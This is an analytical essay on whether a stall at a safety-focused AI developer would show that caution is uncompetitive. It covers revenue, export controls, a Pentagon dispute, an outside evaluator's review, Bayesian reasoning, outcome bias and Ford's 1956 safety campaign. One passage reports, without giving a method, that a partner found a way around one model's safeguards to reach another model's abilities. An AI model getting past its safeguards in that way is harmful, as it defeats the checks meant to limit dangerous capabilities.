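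The case for a seasonal dip is weak. The Wall Street Journal put Anthropic's revenue for 2025 at $4.6 billion, which leaves about $1.2 billion for the first half of that year. The company earned more than that in the third quarter alone, so growth hid any summer dip. A seasonal dip should also have affected Anthropic's rivals, but Mowshowitz says Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI and others. That comparison is uncertain too, since press estimates of OpenAI's annualised revenue in October ranged from about $50 billion to $70 billion.

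The poor reception of the Opus models could have been a large cause, but nobody can tell whether caution contributed to it without knowing what users disliked. If the models were simply worse at users' work, it was an ordinary product failure, but if extra refusals or safety training put users off, it was partly a result of caution. Anthropic's efforts to limit *distillation*, in which other developers train their own systems on Claude's answers, are just as hard to classify. They can keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but they also protect Anthropic's lead, and the company has not disclosed how much revenue they cost.

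Later quarters may help separate these causes. Investor Gavin Baker said growth sped up in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, although Anthropic did not publish a figure for that month. Mowshowitz also expected a strong fourth quarter because he considered the new Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available. If growth recovers while the retention rule stays in place, the rule was probably not the main problem.

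### The export controls and the Pentagon

Almost all of Fable 5's suspension, another proposed cause of the slow third quarter, fell in the second quarter, when revenue grew by 144%. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension on 12 June and lifted its controls on 30 June, and that Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The suspension could have slowed third-quarter growth only indirectly, for instance if customers had switched to a rival or put off a purchase.

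The controls barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models for its customers. The government said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users the abilities of Mythos. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic replied that the methods were "simple" and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

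If the government was right, Anthropic lost those weeks because its safeguards were too weak. If Anthropic was right, officials held it to a stricter standard than its rivals. In either case, the loss did not result from aligning the model. The company's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon may have made officials more willing to act, but they did not cite it, and OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

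That quarrel was about how customers may use Claude. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic later sought assurances that the department would not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic would have avoided this loss by selling the same model without the restrictions.

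The government argues that it cannot rely on a supplier that might restrict a military system. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld one designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from performing national-security work, according to Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). It also found that the order resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not from its public advocacy on AI safety, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports.

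Anthropic calls the designation retaliation for its views. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, largely agreed in August when she struck down a parallel designation under a narrower law. She wrote that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it. Karen LeCraft Henderson, the dissenting judge in the Washington case, objected that the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes both judges. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

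The two courts therefore disagree about whether Anthropic is being penalized for its public statements or for its usage limits. The Washington majority also makes usage limits harder to separate from alignment, because it concluded that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. Anthropic would consider training such restrictions into a model part of making it safe, so a department that objects to them is objecting to some of the company's safety work.

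The direct loss is small, since even the full $200 million is less than 1% of the roughly $35 billion Anthropic earned in the 12 months to September. Indirect losses could be larger, because the department can order its contractors to stop using Claude in their work for it. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could also lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protections, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the February designation.

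## How much a stall can prove

A stall is evidence of a high alignment tax only if it would be more likely with a high tax than with a low one. Developers also stall for ordinary reasons, as Meta and Google did, so the difference may be small. Under *Bayes' rule*, an observer's new odds that the tax is high are their earlier odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of a stall if the tax is high divided by its probability if the tax is low.

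Let $T$ be the hypothesis that the alignment tax is large enough to cost a leading developer its place, and let $S$ be a stall by a careful leader. Then

$$\frac{P(T \mid S)}{P(\text{not } T \mid S)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not } T)} \times \frac{P(S \mid T)}{P(S \mid \text{not } T)}$$

The vertical bar means "given". Odds compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of 30% is the same as odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability.

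### Two observers of the same stall

Suppose an observer gives $T$ a probability of 30% before the stall. She thinks a careful leader would have a 60% chance of stalling over the next few years if the tax were that large, and a 40% chance otherwise. (These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.) The likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5, so her odds rise from 0.43 to 0.64. Her probability rises to 0.64/1.64, or 39%, so she should still consider a large tax less likely than not.

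A second observer agrees with her except that he thinks a careful leader would have only a 10% chance of stalling without a large tax. His likelihood ratio is 60/10, or 6, so his odds rise to 2.57 and his belief that caution is uncompetitive rises to 72%, although he knows nothing about the company that she doesn't. The industry's history is too short to show how often developers stall without a large tax. The rough base rate from Meta and Google was a 55% chance of stalling within three years, with a confidence interval from 9% to 94%, which includes both observers' figures.

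The same arithmetic applies to success. If the careful company keeps its place, the first observer's likelihood ratio is 40/60 and her belief in a large tax falls to 22%.

A developer that markets itself on safety may also have borne little of the tax. If the first observer thinks there is only an even chance that the company was actually more careful than its rivals, the probability of a stall under $T$ drops to 50%, halfway between 60% and 40%. The likelihood ratio is then 1.25, so the stall raises her belief in $T$ only to 35%.

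### When another cause is known

Suppose there is also a 40% chance that the company was short of computing power, whether or not the tax is large. Without a large tax, the company stalls 80% of the time if it has a shortage and 13.3% of the time if it doesn't. The overall chance of a stall is then 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 13.3% = 40%, the first observer's figure. A large tax stalls a third of the companies that would not otherwise have stalled. This raises the two probabilities to 86.7% and 42.2%, and the overall chance to 60%, also her figure.

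| | Shortage confirmed | Shortage ruled out | Nothing known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a stall without a large tax | 80% | 13.3% | 40% |
| Chance of a stall with a large tax | 86.7% | 42.2% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.08 | 3.17 | 1.5 |
| Belief in a large tax after the stall | 32% | 58% | 39% |
| Chance that this stall would not have happened without the tax | 2% | 39% | 13% |

If investigators confirm the shortage, the odds become 0.43 × 1.08 = 0.46 and belief in a large tax ends at 32%, slightly above the original 30%. The shortage alone made a stall so likely that the tax could add little to its probability. Statisticians call this *explaining away*. The confirmed shortage removes most of the support that the stall seemed to provide for a large tax, but it is not evidence against one. If investigators rule the shortage out, the odds become 0.43 × 3.17 = 1.36 and belief rises to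 58%.

The last row of the table gives the chance that a large tax caused this particular stall. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies like this one, 300 face a large tax. Of those 300, 180 stall, but 120 of those 180 would have stalled anyway, so the tax caused only 60 stalls. Another 280 companies stall among the 700 that face no large tax. The tax therefore caused 60 of the 460 stalls, or 13%. An observer can reasonably think there's a 39% chance that the company faces a large tax and still consider it unlikely that the tax caused the stall. Confirming the shortage reduces the chance that the tax caused it to about 2%.

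This reasoning fails if caution caused the shortage. A developer might run short because it gave much of its computing power to safety research, so confirming the shortage would not rule out that caution held it back. Anthropic's newest classifiers add only about 1% to the cost of running a model, far too little to explain its shortage of capacity in the third quarter of 2026. Its safety research could have contributed more, which is one reason to want figures on how a developer divides its computing power.

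### One company has no comparison group

To measure how much caution hurt Anthropic, an analyst would need to compare it with a company that had made all the same choices except the cautious ones. Its rivals are poor substitutes because they differ from it in other ways too. Anthropic is younger than Google, Meta or OpenAI. It relies on selling its models to businesses, while Google and Meta can cover the cost of mistakes with advertising revenue. The companies also differ in size and computing power. With five companies at or near the frontier and at least five differences between them, almost any of these differences could explain a gap in growth equally well.

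More cases would help. If each stall by a careful developer had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and the stalls were independent, it would take eight to raise the first observer's belief from 30% to above 90%. There aren't eight safety-branded developers at the frontier. Any new ones would probably buy chips from the same suppliers and raise money from the same investors, so their stalls wouldn't be independent.

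Comparisons within one company are more promising, because a single precaution often affects some customers and not others. Fable 5's data retention rule, for example, presumably mattered most to businesses that had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data. Suppose these businesses' spending had been growing at the same pace as other businesses' spending, but after the launch theirs grew by 20% while the others' grew by 35%. The gap of 15 percentage points would estimate how much the rule reduced growth among the affected businesses. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. It only works if the two groups would have kept growing at the same pace without the rule, and that could easily be false. Banks and hospitals, for instance, may be especially likely to want their data deleted and may also be slower to adopt any new model.

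In August, Anthropic updated Fable 5 so that it diverted far fewer biology questions, which offers another test. If the diversions had been driving customers away, use by biology companies should have grown faster after the update than use by other customers. An analyst would also want to check whether biology companies were buying more from rivals at the same time, since a general rise in their demand would look like a response to the update.

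These methods work much less well for a delay, because a late model reaches every customer late. The analyst has to compare the company with its rivals before, during and after the delay instead. For example, Anthropic's share of new business contracts might have fallen during the four months when it held Mythos back, then recovered after the June release. That would suggest the company lost customers because of the delay, unless a rival had released a strong model in the same months.

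### The records that would separate the causes

The most useful record of a delay is a dated plan that the company wrote before the delay. It shows what the company intended before anyone knew how training would go, so managers can't later present a failed run as a precaution. The company would also need to log when each model entered and left each safety check, and what other work was unfinished at the time.

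Suppose a safety review takes 20 days, and engineers meanwhile need 25 days to prepare the servers that will run the model. The review doesn't delay the release, because the model couldn't have gone out sooner. If the servers take only 12 days, the review delays the release by eight days. Adding up the length of every safety review would therefore overstate the delay, possibly by a lot.

Figures for staff and computing power would show what a developer gave up between delays. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposed that frontier developers measure how much of their research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic published a snapshot of its own figures and said that outside evaluators would monitor them. The third measure bears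 most directly on the alignment tax. But one company's share of computing power spent on safety is hard to interpret, because only a difference from its rivals can explain why it fell behind them. Safety and product work also overlap. For example, training Claude to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

Companies often ask departing customers why they are leaving, and the answers could help distinguish those who left over refused requests from those who left over high prices, usage limits or a better model elsewhere. People don't always give the real reason, so it would help to check their answers against usage logs. If customers who left had run into safeguards no more often than customers who stayed, the safeguards probably weren't why they left.

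### METR's review inside Anthropic

In autumn 2026, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) carried out an investigation of roughly this kind. It was trying to explain why Anthropic had sped up, and a stall would pose the same problem in reverse. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

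METR had unusually broad access to Anthropic. Its account, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute, headcount, internal staff surveys, about 15 interviews with key staff, and attributions of progress to particular employees. An investigator could use such data to check whether a stall followed the departure of important researchers. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded certain topics.

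This access let METR rule out one possible cause. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's conclusion that "the acceleration was not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute". An outsider who saw Anthropic signing enormous contracts for computing power might well have guessed the opposite. Ruling out this cause made the remaining explanations more likely, just as ruling out a shortage does in the example.

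METR was less certain about how much the remaining causes contributed. Bot Mutiny reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, and called that judgement substantially uncertain. Other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. The size of the acceleration also depended on the comparison. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the company's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others are. METR also changed its view of the bottlenecks on further progress several times as it got more detailed information. So eleven weeks of inside access narrowed the explanations without settling how much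 each one mattered, and there is no reason to expect more from a review of a stall.

The review also found a gap between Anthropic's public and internal positions. The Indian Express reports that METR saw data on three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at the public models can still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument fails once the internal models are included. A company that held back its best models could therefore look stalled while its research was moving faster than ever.

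Public documents can also mislead in smaller ways. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put AI's speed-up of the company's research at less than a factor of two. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. The public statement was not false, but it was firmer than Anthropic's own view. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

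Outsiders can check only part of METR's work. METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this and lists what it could and could not discuss. It adds that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, which readers cannot weigh for themselves.

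Bot Mutiny mentions in passing the most frustrating gap for anyone interested in the alignment tax. METR had planned to check how Anthropic splits its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Bot Mutiny gives no reason. The split may have been hard to define or too sensitive to share. Anthropic's own figures remain the main source for one of the numbers that would matter most after a stall.

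Later reviews may be able to publish more. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the broader terms Anthropic agreed to in October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question. Customer data and model architecture remain off limits. The customer data exclusion may well cover the records of why customers left, and METR might be unable to tell whether a new design had failed if it cannot see the design.

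Experts told Reuters that independence was a concern because developers choose their own evaluators. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without such a conflict reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator that blamed a client's stall on bad management would take the same risk.

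### Whether anyone could audit the November date

Anthropic's next model has been delayed, but as Tech Trenches objected, nobody outside the company saw the original November date. So if Anthropic later fell behind and blamed the delay, no one could check from public records how many weeks it had lost.

The prospectus of 26 October shows that Anthropic did not invent the delay for Amodei's essay of 30 November. It also included a warning to investors that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors. But it does not prove that training would have started in November, or that safety was the reason it didn't.

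An auditor would have to check whether the run could have started on time without the precaution. If the chips had not arrived or the researchers had not settled on a design, the precaution delayed the run by less than six weeks, and perhaps not at all. The auditor would also want to know what happened to the computing power Anthropic had reserved for November and December. If the company used it to serve customers or to test designs for the January run, it recovered part of the loss.

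An insider could verify all of this. METR's review identified the months in which three unreleased models finished training, and METR staff were still at Anthropic when it filed the prospectus. Someone with similar access could probably have seen the November plan while it was still in force. The essay of 30 November calls for a law that puts evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Anthropic could meet most of the objection before any such law passes by giving each training schedule to an evaluator when the company adopts it, and letting the evaluator report any change and the reason for it.

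### What disclosure would tell rivals

Anthropic defends its redactions by arguing that openness could itself make AI more dangerous. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a serious argument, although the secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much of each redaction is for safety.

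The argument has less force for the records that would explain a stall. Anthropic removed estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks, all of which could help a rival build a better model. Knowing how many days a model waited for a safety review would help a rival little. Some other records are more sensitive, since rivals could learn from a training schedule when to expect the next release and use departing customers' complaints to guide their own sales. Publishing such records a year late would remove most of their commercial value, but investors and legislators would have drawn their conclusions long before then.

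An evaluator could instead see everything promptly and publish only its conclusions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, warns against relying on this kind of arrangement for judgements about risk. She argues that evaluators can't simply verify companies' claims about losing control of AI, because the science is immature and has no settled methods for measuring the risk. Her argument also applies to stalls, because nobody has an agreed method for dividing the blame between caution, a shortage of chips and a bad design. Readers who saw only the verdict would have to trust the method as well as the evaluator. This matters less for the delays themselves, since counting the days a finished model spent waiting takes much less judgement.

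A stalled company would also have reasons to disclose selectively. It might prefer investors to hear about a temporary chip shortage rather than a failed training run. If observers knew that the company would publish its computing records whenever the records showed a shortage, they could infer from its silence that there was none, and in the example their belief in a large tax would rise to 58%. A developer avoids this problem if it agrees on what an evaluator will publish before it knows whether the records will be flattering.

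A company that publishes its records alone also puts itself at a disadvantage, since rivals learn from them and reveal nothing in return. If all frontier developers had to report the same figures, each would learn about the others, and analysts could compare how much computing power and time the companies devote to safety. Five companies would still be too few to isolate the effect of caution from every other difference, but analysts could at least rule out some explanations. If the stalled company had devoted no more to safety than the rivals that overtook it, its safety work could hardly explain why it fell behind.

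## Why observers may blame caution too readily

Most observers of a stalled AI developer would decide what went wrong without waiting for an auditor's records. They would know the result and the company's reputation, and hear explanations from people with something to gain. Psychologists and management researchers have studied how people explain success and failure with this kind of limited information. Their findings suggest that many people would blame caution more firmly than the evidence allowed, although none of the studies tested AI developers and most of the experiments used students.

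### What people infer from a result

In 1975 the management researcher Barry Staw gave groups of students a 30-minute financial puzzle and then told each group that it had done well or badly. He had made these reports up and assigned them at random, and the groups had performed about equally. As Rosenzweig (2007) recounts in *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance*, students who were told that their group had done well remembered it as more cohesive, more open to change and better at communicating than the other students remembered theirs.

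The students may have relied on the reports because they had learned so little about each other in half an hour. McElroy, Chacko and Downey (1979), in *Attribution of the 'causes' of performance*, tested this by repeating the exercise with new groups and with groups that had worked together for 12 weeks. The new groups reproduced Staw's result almost exactly, and having worked together offset the effect of the reports less than the researchers had expected. Long familiarity with a company may therefore do little to prevent the same mistake. The measurements were rough, though. McElroy (1979) points out in *The Attribution Process and Organization Research* that Staw measured some traits with a single question.

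Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested for *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when one knows everything the decision-maker knew. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that can relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The researchers asked the last eight students whether the result should count. Seven said no, but their ratings showed the bias too.

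In the last of the five experiments, 111 students read about another student who chose between two decks of cards. A red card would win $20 each for the participant and the student. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. The student drew from the unknown deck first and then switched. After two wins, 13 participants became more willing to let this student choose for them and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. Yet the losing student had made the better decision, because that student switched after the unknown deck produced a black card, while the winning student switched despite drawing a red one.

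*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart operation case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one result. On average, they rated the physician's decision 1.81 when the patient lived and 0.45 when the patient died. The sample is much larger, but the study covers a single medical scenario. Opinions about the bias also differed from those in 1988. Only 44 participants thought the result should not count, and even they rated the decision higher when the patient lived.

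Baron and Hershey consider it reasonable to judge a decision by its result when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, and outsiders seldom know what a developer knew when it delayed a model. A stall should therefore change their opinion of the decision somewhat, though often only slightly under Bayes' rule. In the experiments, people changed their opinions even when they learned nothing new about the decision from the result. The students' task was also easier in one respect, because they knew that the operation had killed the patient, whereas observers of a stalled developer would have to work out what caused the stall.

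### Why caution would come to mind

The *halo effect* is the tendency to infer specific traits from a general impression. Rosenzweig's main example is the computer maker Dell, which Fortune ranked the world's most admired company in 2005. Two years later its performance had slumped, and commentators blamed complacency, hubris and a reluctance to change. Rosenzweig doubts that Dell was complacent, because it had been moving into storage, printers and televisions and finding new ways to cut costs. He argues that Cisco, IBM and ABB were also praised and then criticized without having changed much. His account is also retrospective, and he picked examples that suit his argument. It is still plausible, as he argues, that people infer culture, leadership and attention to customers from profits because profits are easier to measure.

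Caution is also hard for outsiders to measure. They might call a company's release policy "responsible" while revenue is growing and call the same policy "timid" after growth stalls. The halo effect could also work in the other direction. People who think of caution as good management might conclude that a failing company had never really been careful. Their conclusion probably depends on whether they already saw caution as a strength or a handicap.

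Baron and Hershey suggest another mechanism, in which a bad result reminds people of the arguments against a decision. A death on the operating table, for instance, makes them think of the risks of surgery. Baron and Hershey found some evidence for this when a physician had chosen the operation, but not when the patient had, so it can explain only part of the bias. The argument that caution might lose a safety-branded developer its lead is already familiar, and Anthropic makes it in its own prospectus. A stall would seem to confirm that argument, whereas most people would not be expecting a failed training run or a late delivery of chips, and might never hear of one. When Llama 4 disappointed, Meta had no comparable reputation for caution that people could blame, and accounts of the failure discussed the model's design and the researchers who had left.

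The claim that people would blame a company's best-known trait for its failure is still an inference, because none of the experiments described here asked participants why a company with one famous trait and several hidden problems had failed.

Observers can guard against some of this. The McKinsey Quarterly (2007) recommends asking what one would think of a company's culture or execution without knowing its results. An analyst could list now which of Anthropic's precautions seem excessive, and consult the list if the company later stalls. Aiyer and colleagues also cite Sezer and others (2016), who reduced outcome bias by drawing people's attention to the decision-maker's intentions before they gave a verdict.

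### Who supplies the explanation

Companies explain their results every year in letters to shareholders. Bettman and Weitz (1983) found that managers tend to take credit in these letters for good results and blame outside causes for poor ones. Tsang (2002), in *Self‐Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports*, found the same general pattern in 208 annual reports from Singapore, published in 1985 and 1994. Clapham and Schwenk (1991), in *Self-serving attributions, managerial cognition, and company performance*, found it in the letters of public utilities. Researchers disagree about whether managers are protecting their image or sincerely see things this way, but shareholders get a one-sided account in either case.

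A stalled AI developer might not follow this pattern. In 1984 Salancik and Meindl compared 18 years of shareholder reports from companies with stable and unstable performance. Managers of the unstable companies more often claimed responsibility for both good and bad results, and seemed reluctant to blame events they could not control. Salancik and Meindl argue that these managers had little real control and wanted to look as if they had it. A single release can change an AI developer's position, so AI developers may be more like the unstable companies than like utilities.

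"We were careful" is an attractive explanation for a company that has fallen behind. If it blames late chips, it admits that it depends on others, and if it blames a poor design choice, it admits a mistake. By blaming caution, it takes responsibility for the delay and gets credit for good intentions. But a listed company takes a legal risk if it misleads shareholders, and investors may prefer a temporary shortage to a continuing policy. A company might therefore emphasise the shortage to investors and its principles to recruits.

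A company that overtakes a competitor would usually credit its own better models, but a rival criticized for weak precautions also has a reason to say that the loser was too careful, since this makes its own conduct look realistic. Opponents of regulation could use the same story to warn that safety rules make companies less competitive. Safety advocates have reason to deny that caution was to blame and to point to chips or management instead, or to say, as "MisAnthropic" already does, that the company was not safe in the first place.

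If a stalled developer and its rivals all blamed caution, listeners might find the agreement more convincing than they should, because people expect competitors to contradict each other. In this case both sides would benefit from the same explanation, though that wouldn't make it wrong.

Scholars are also under some pressure to supply explanations. According to *Organizational Performance as a Dependent Variable*, management researchers have one audience that wants advice on improving performance and another that wants rigour. In response, they sometimes warn that their data cannot show what causes performance, and then infer causes anyway. A journalist with a deadline, or an analyst whose clients want to know why a share price fell, presumably feels more pressure to give an explanation than to be rigorous.

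### How a mistaken verdict spreads

Observers also learn from one another. In 1992 Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published models of how this can go wrong even when everybody reasons sensibly. In an *information cascade*, people follow the choices of those before them and disregard their own evidence, so later observers learn nothing new from their choices.

Suppose a developer has stalled because of a chip shortage, but observers initially consider caution an equally likely cause. Each observer privately finds one piece of evidence, which points to the true cause two times in three and so doubles or halves the odds that caution was to blame. The observers announce their verdicts one after another, and each hears the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. If the odds are even, an observer goes by their own evidence.

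| Observer | Own evidence points to | Odds from earlier verdicts | Odds with own evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Caution | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | Caution |
| Second | Caution | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 | Caution |
| Third | Shortage | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | Caution |
| Fourth | Shortage | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | Caution |

The first two observers happen to find misleading evidence and blame caution. The third has evidence for the true cause, the shortage, but reasonably concludes that two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The fourth observer learns nothing from her verdict, since she would have blamed caution whatever she had found. He is therefore in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him. A hundred observers could all blame caution even if 98 of them had evidence that pointed to the shortage.

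The first two observers are both wrong 1/9 of the time and both right 4/9 of the time. Otherwise their verdicts cancel out and the third observer starts afresh, so one in five cascades is mistaken. If 100 observers pooled their evidence instead and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than one time in 1,000.

A reputation for caution makes the problem worse. Suppose observers start out 60% confident that caution was to blame, because caution is the main thing they know about the company. One mistaken verdict is then enough to start a cascade, and the chance that the observers end up blaming caution for a failure caused by a chip shortage rises from 20% to 43%.

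Even a long cascade is fragile, because it depends on very little evidence. In the example, the odds from earlier verdicts stay at 4 to 1 no matter how many people join. Suppose someone then publishes a single piece of evidence for the shortage, no better than what each observer already has. The odds fall to 2 to 1, so the next observer who has found evidence for the shortage is back at even odds and follows their own evidence. A dated training plan or an outside evaluator's report could do more, because people would have reason to trust it more than their own evidence. This assumes that observers realise how little the later verdicts add. If they count 100 verdicts as 100 pieces of evidence, one document will not change their minds.

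The model probably exaggerates the danger for AI developers, because analysts usually publish some of their reasons along with their conclusions and don't speak one at a time. But every observer in the model is honest, and some of the first people to explain a stall would be those with the strongest motives to mislead.

### Investors who lose money by being wrong

Professional investors have better data than the participants in these experiments and more reason to use it. Anthropic's prospectus gives them quarterly revenue, customer numbers and the cost of computing power. An investor who blames caution for problems caused by a temporary chip shortage may sell shares too cheaply to someone who has checked. Prices also weaken cascades. In the example, the hundredth observer faces no extra penalty for agreeing with the other 99. But a share becomes cheaper as more people sell it, so anyone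 with evidence that the sellers are wrong has more to gain from buying.

Evidence from other fields suggests that expertise and incentives reduce the bias but do not remove it. Aiyer and colleagues mention research in medicine suggesting that seniority weakens it. They also cite Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), who found that basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even when the loss was too narrow to tell them much. Coaches know their teams well and have strong incentives to judge them correctly. Another study they cite, König-Kersting and others (2021), found that results affected people's trust in financial agents even though the results were due to chance.

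Investors are also paid to predict a company's value, which they can sometimes do without knowing why the company stalled. A fund manager who knows that chips were the problem may still sell if she expects everyone else to blame caution. Another may value Anthropic correctly and still overestimate what caution would cost the next company. Market prices may not reveal his mistake, because a careful start-up that cannot raise money has no share price, and he may never find out what it would have been worth.

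## Two earlier cases: Ford in 1956 and Google in 2022

Ford and Google each suffered a setback that people in their industries blamed on caution. Ford advertised the safety of its 1956 cars, and Chevrolet outsold it. Google was still keeping its chatbot from the public when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Neither company had built its reputation on safety, so these are only partial parallels to a stall at Anthropic. But both changed course because of what they thought had gone wrong, and enough time has passed to check whether they were right.

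### Ford's Lifeguard campaign

By the end of 1954, researchers at Cornell University had concluded from crash reports that ejection from a car more than doubled the risk of a significant injury. Many drivers believed that being thrown clear would save them. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US Department of Transportation, describes Ford's response. Its safety engineer, Alex Haynes, and the head of the Ford Division, Robert McNamara, backed a package called Lifeguard for the 1956 models. Every car got stronger door latches, a steering wheel with a recessed hub, and a mirror designed to hold its glass if it broke. Buyers could add padding for the dashboard and sun visors for $16, or padding and seat belts for $25.

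The better latches cost only 50 cents a door, according to John Jacobus in Automotive History Review (2022). At $5 each, five seat belts in every car would have cost Ford more than $37.5 million over the year, and it was unsure that customers wanted them, so it made them optional. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30% to $21.8 million and reserved a third of that, about $7.3 million, for safety. No carmaker had ever promoted safety on this scale.

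The cars went on sale in late September 1955. Ford competed strongly until late December, when General Motors (GM), the owner of Chevrolet, began to pull ahead. In late January, Ford's management told its public relations department to play down safety and promote performance and styling. The new advertisements appeared in March, and by late summer Ford's advertising no longer mentioned safety. However, *Sales Ad Saturday*, a post on a car enthusiasts' blog, notes that Ford kept offering safety options under the Lifeguard name until 1960.

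Other carmakers concluded that "safety doesn't sell". The phrase became a chapter title in Joel Eastman's history *Styling vs. Safety*. The Detroit Bureau, a car industry news site, says it was conventional wisdom for decades. Henry Ford II supposedly complained that "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars". Curbside Classic's *1956 Ford Customline* repeats the remark without giving a source.

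Many people in the industry had believed something like this before the campaign began. GM thought that any mention of accidents would spoil the fun of driving and hurt sales. Nash, a smaller company, had put belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that only 1,000 had been used. *The Influence of Ralph Nader's Book, Unsafe at Any Speed* (Gringhuis, 1969) shows that this was a poor test of whether safety sells, because Nash had presented the belts as part of its reclining seats and some owners didn't know they were there. Still, an executive who remembered the Nash belts would have been easy to persuade in 1956 that safety doesn't sell.

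### Whether safety hurt Ford's sales

Ford's sales fell sharply in 1956, but so did everyone else's. Chevrolet had also outsold Ford in 1954 and 1955, when Ford was not advertising safety. If the safety campaign drove customers away, Ford should have done worse than the market.

| Measure, 1956 against 1955 | Ford | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory sales, whole company | down 25.5% | industry down 26.6% | Ronan |
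| Share of new registrations, whole company | 27.6% to 28.4% | GM steady at 50.8% | Ronan |
| Cars produced, Ford and Chevrolet brands | down 3% | Chevrolet down 8% | *Sales Ad Saturday* |
| Market share, Ford and Chevrolet brands | almost unchanged | Chevrolet up 2.8 points | Gringhuis |

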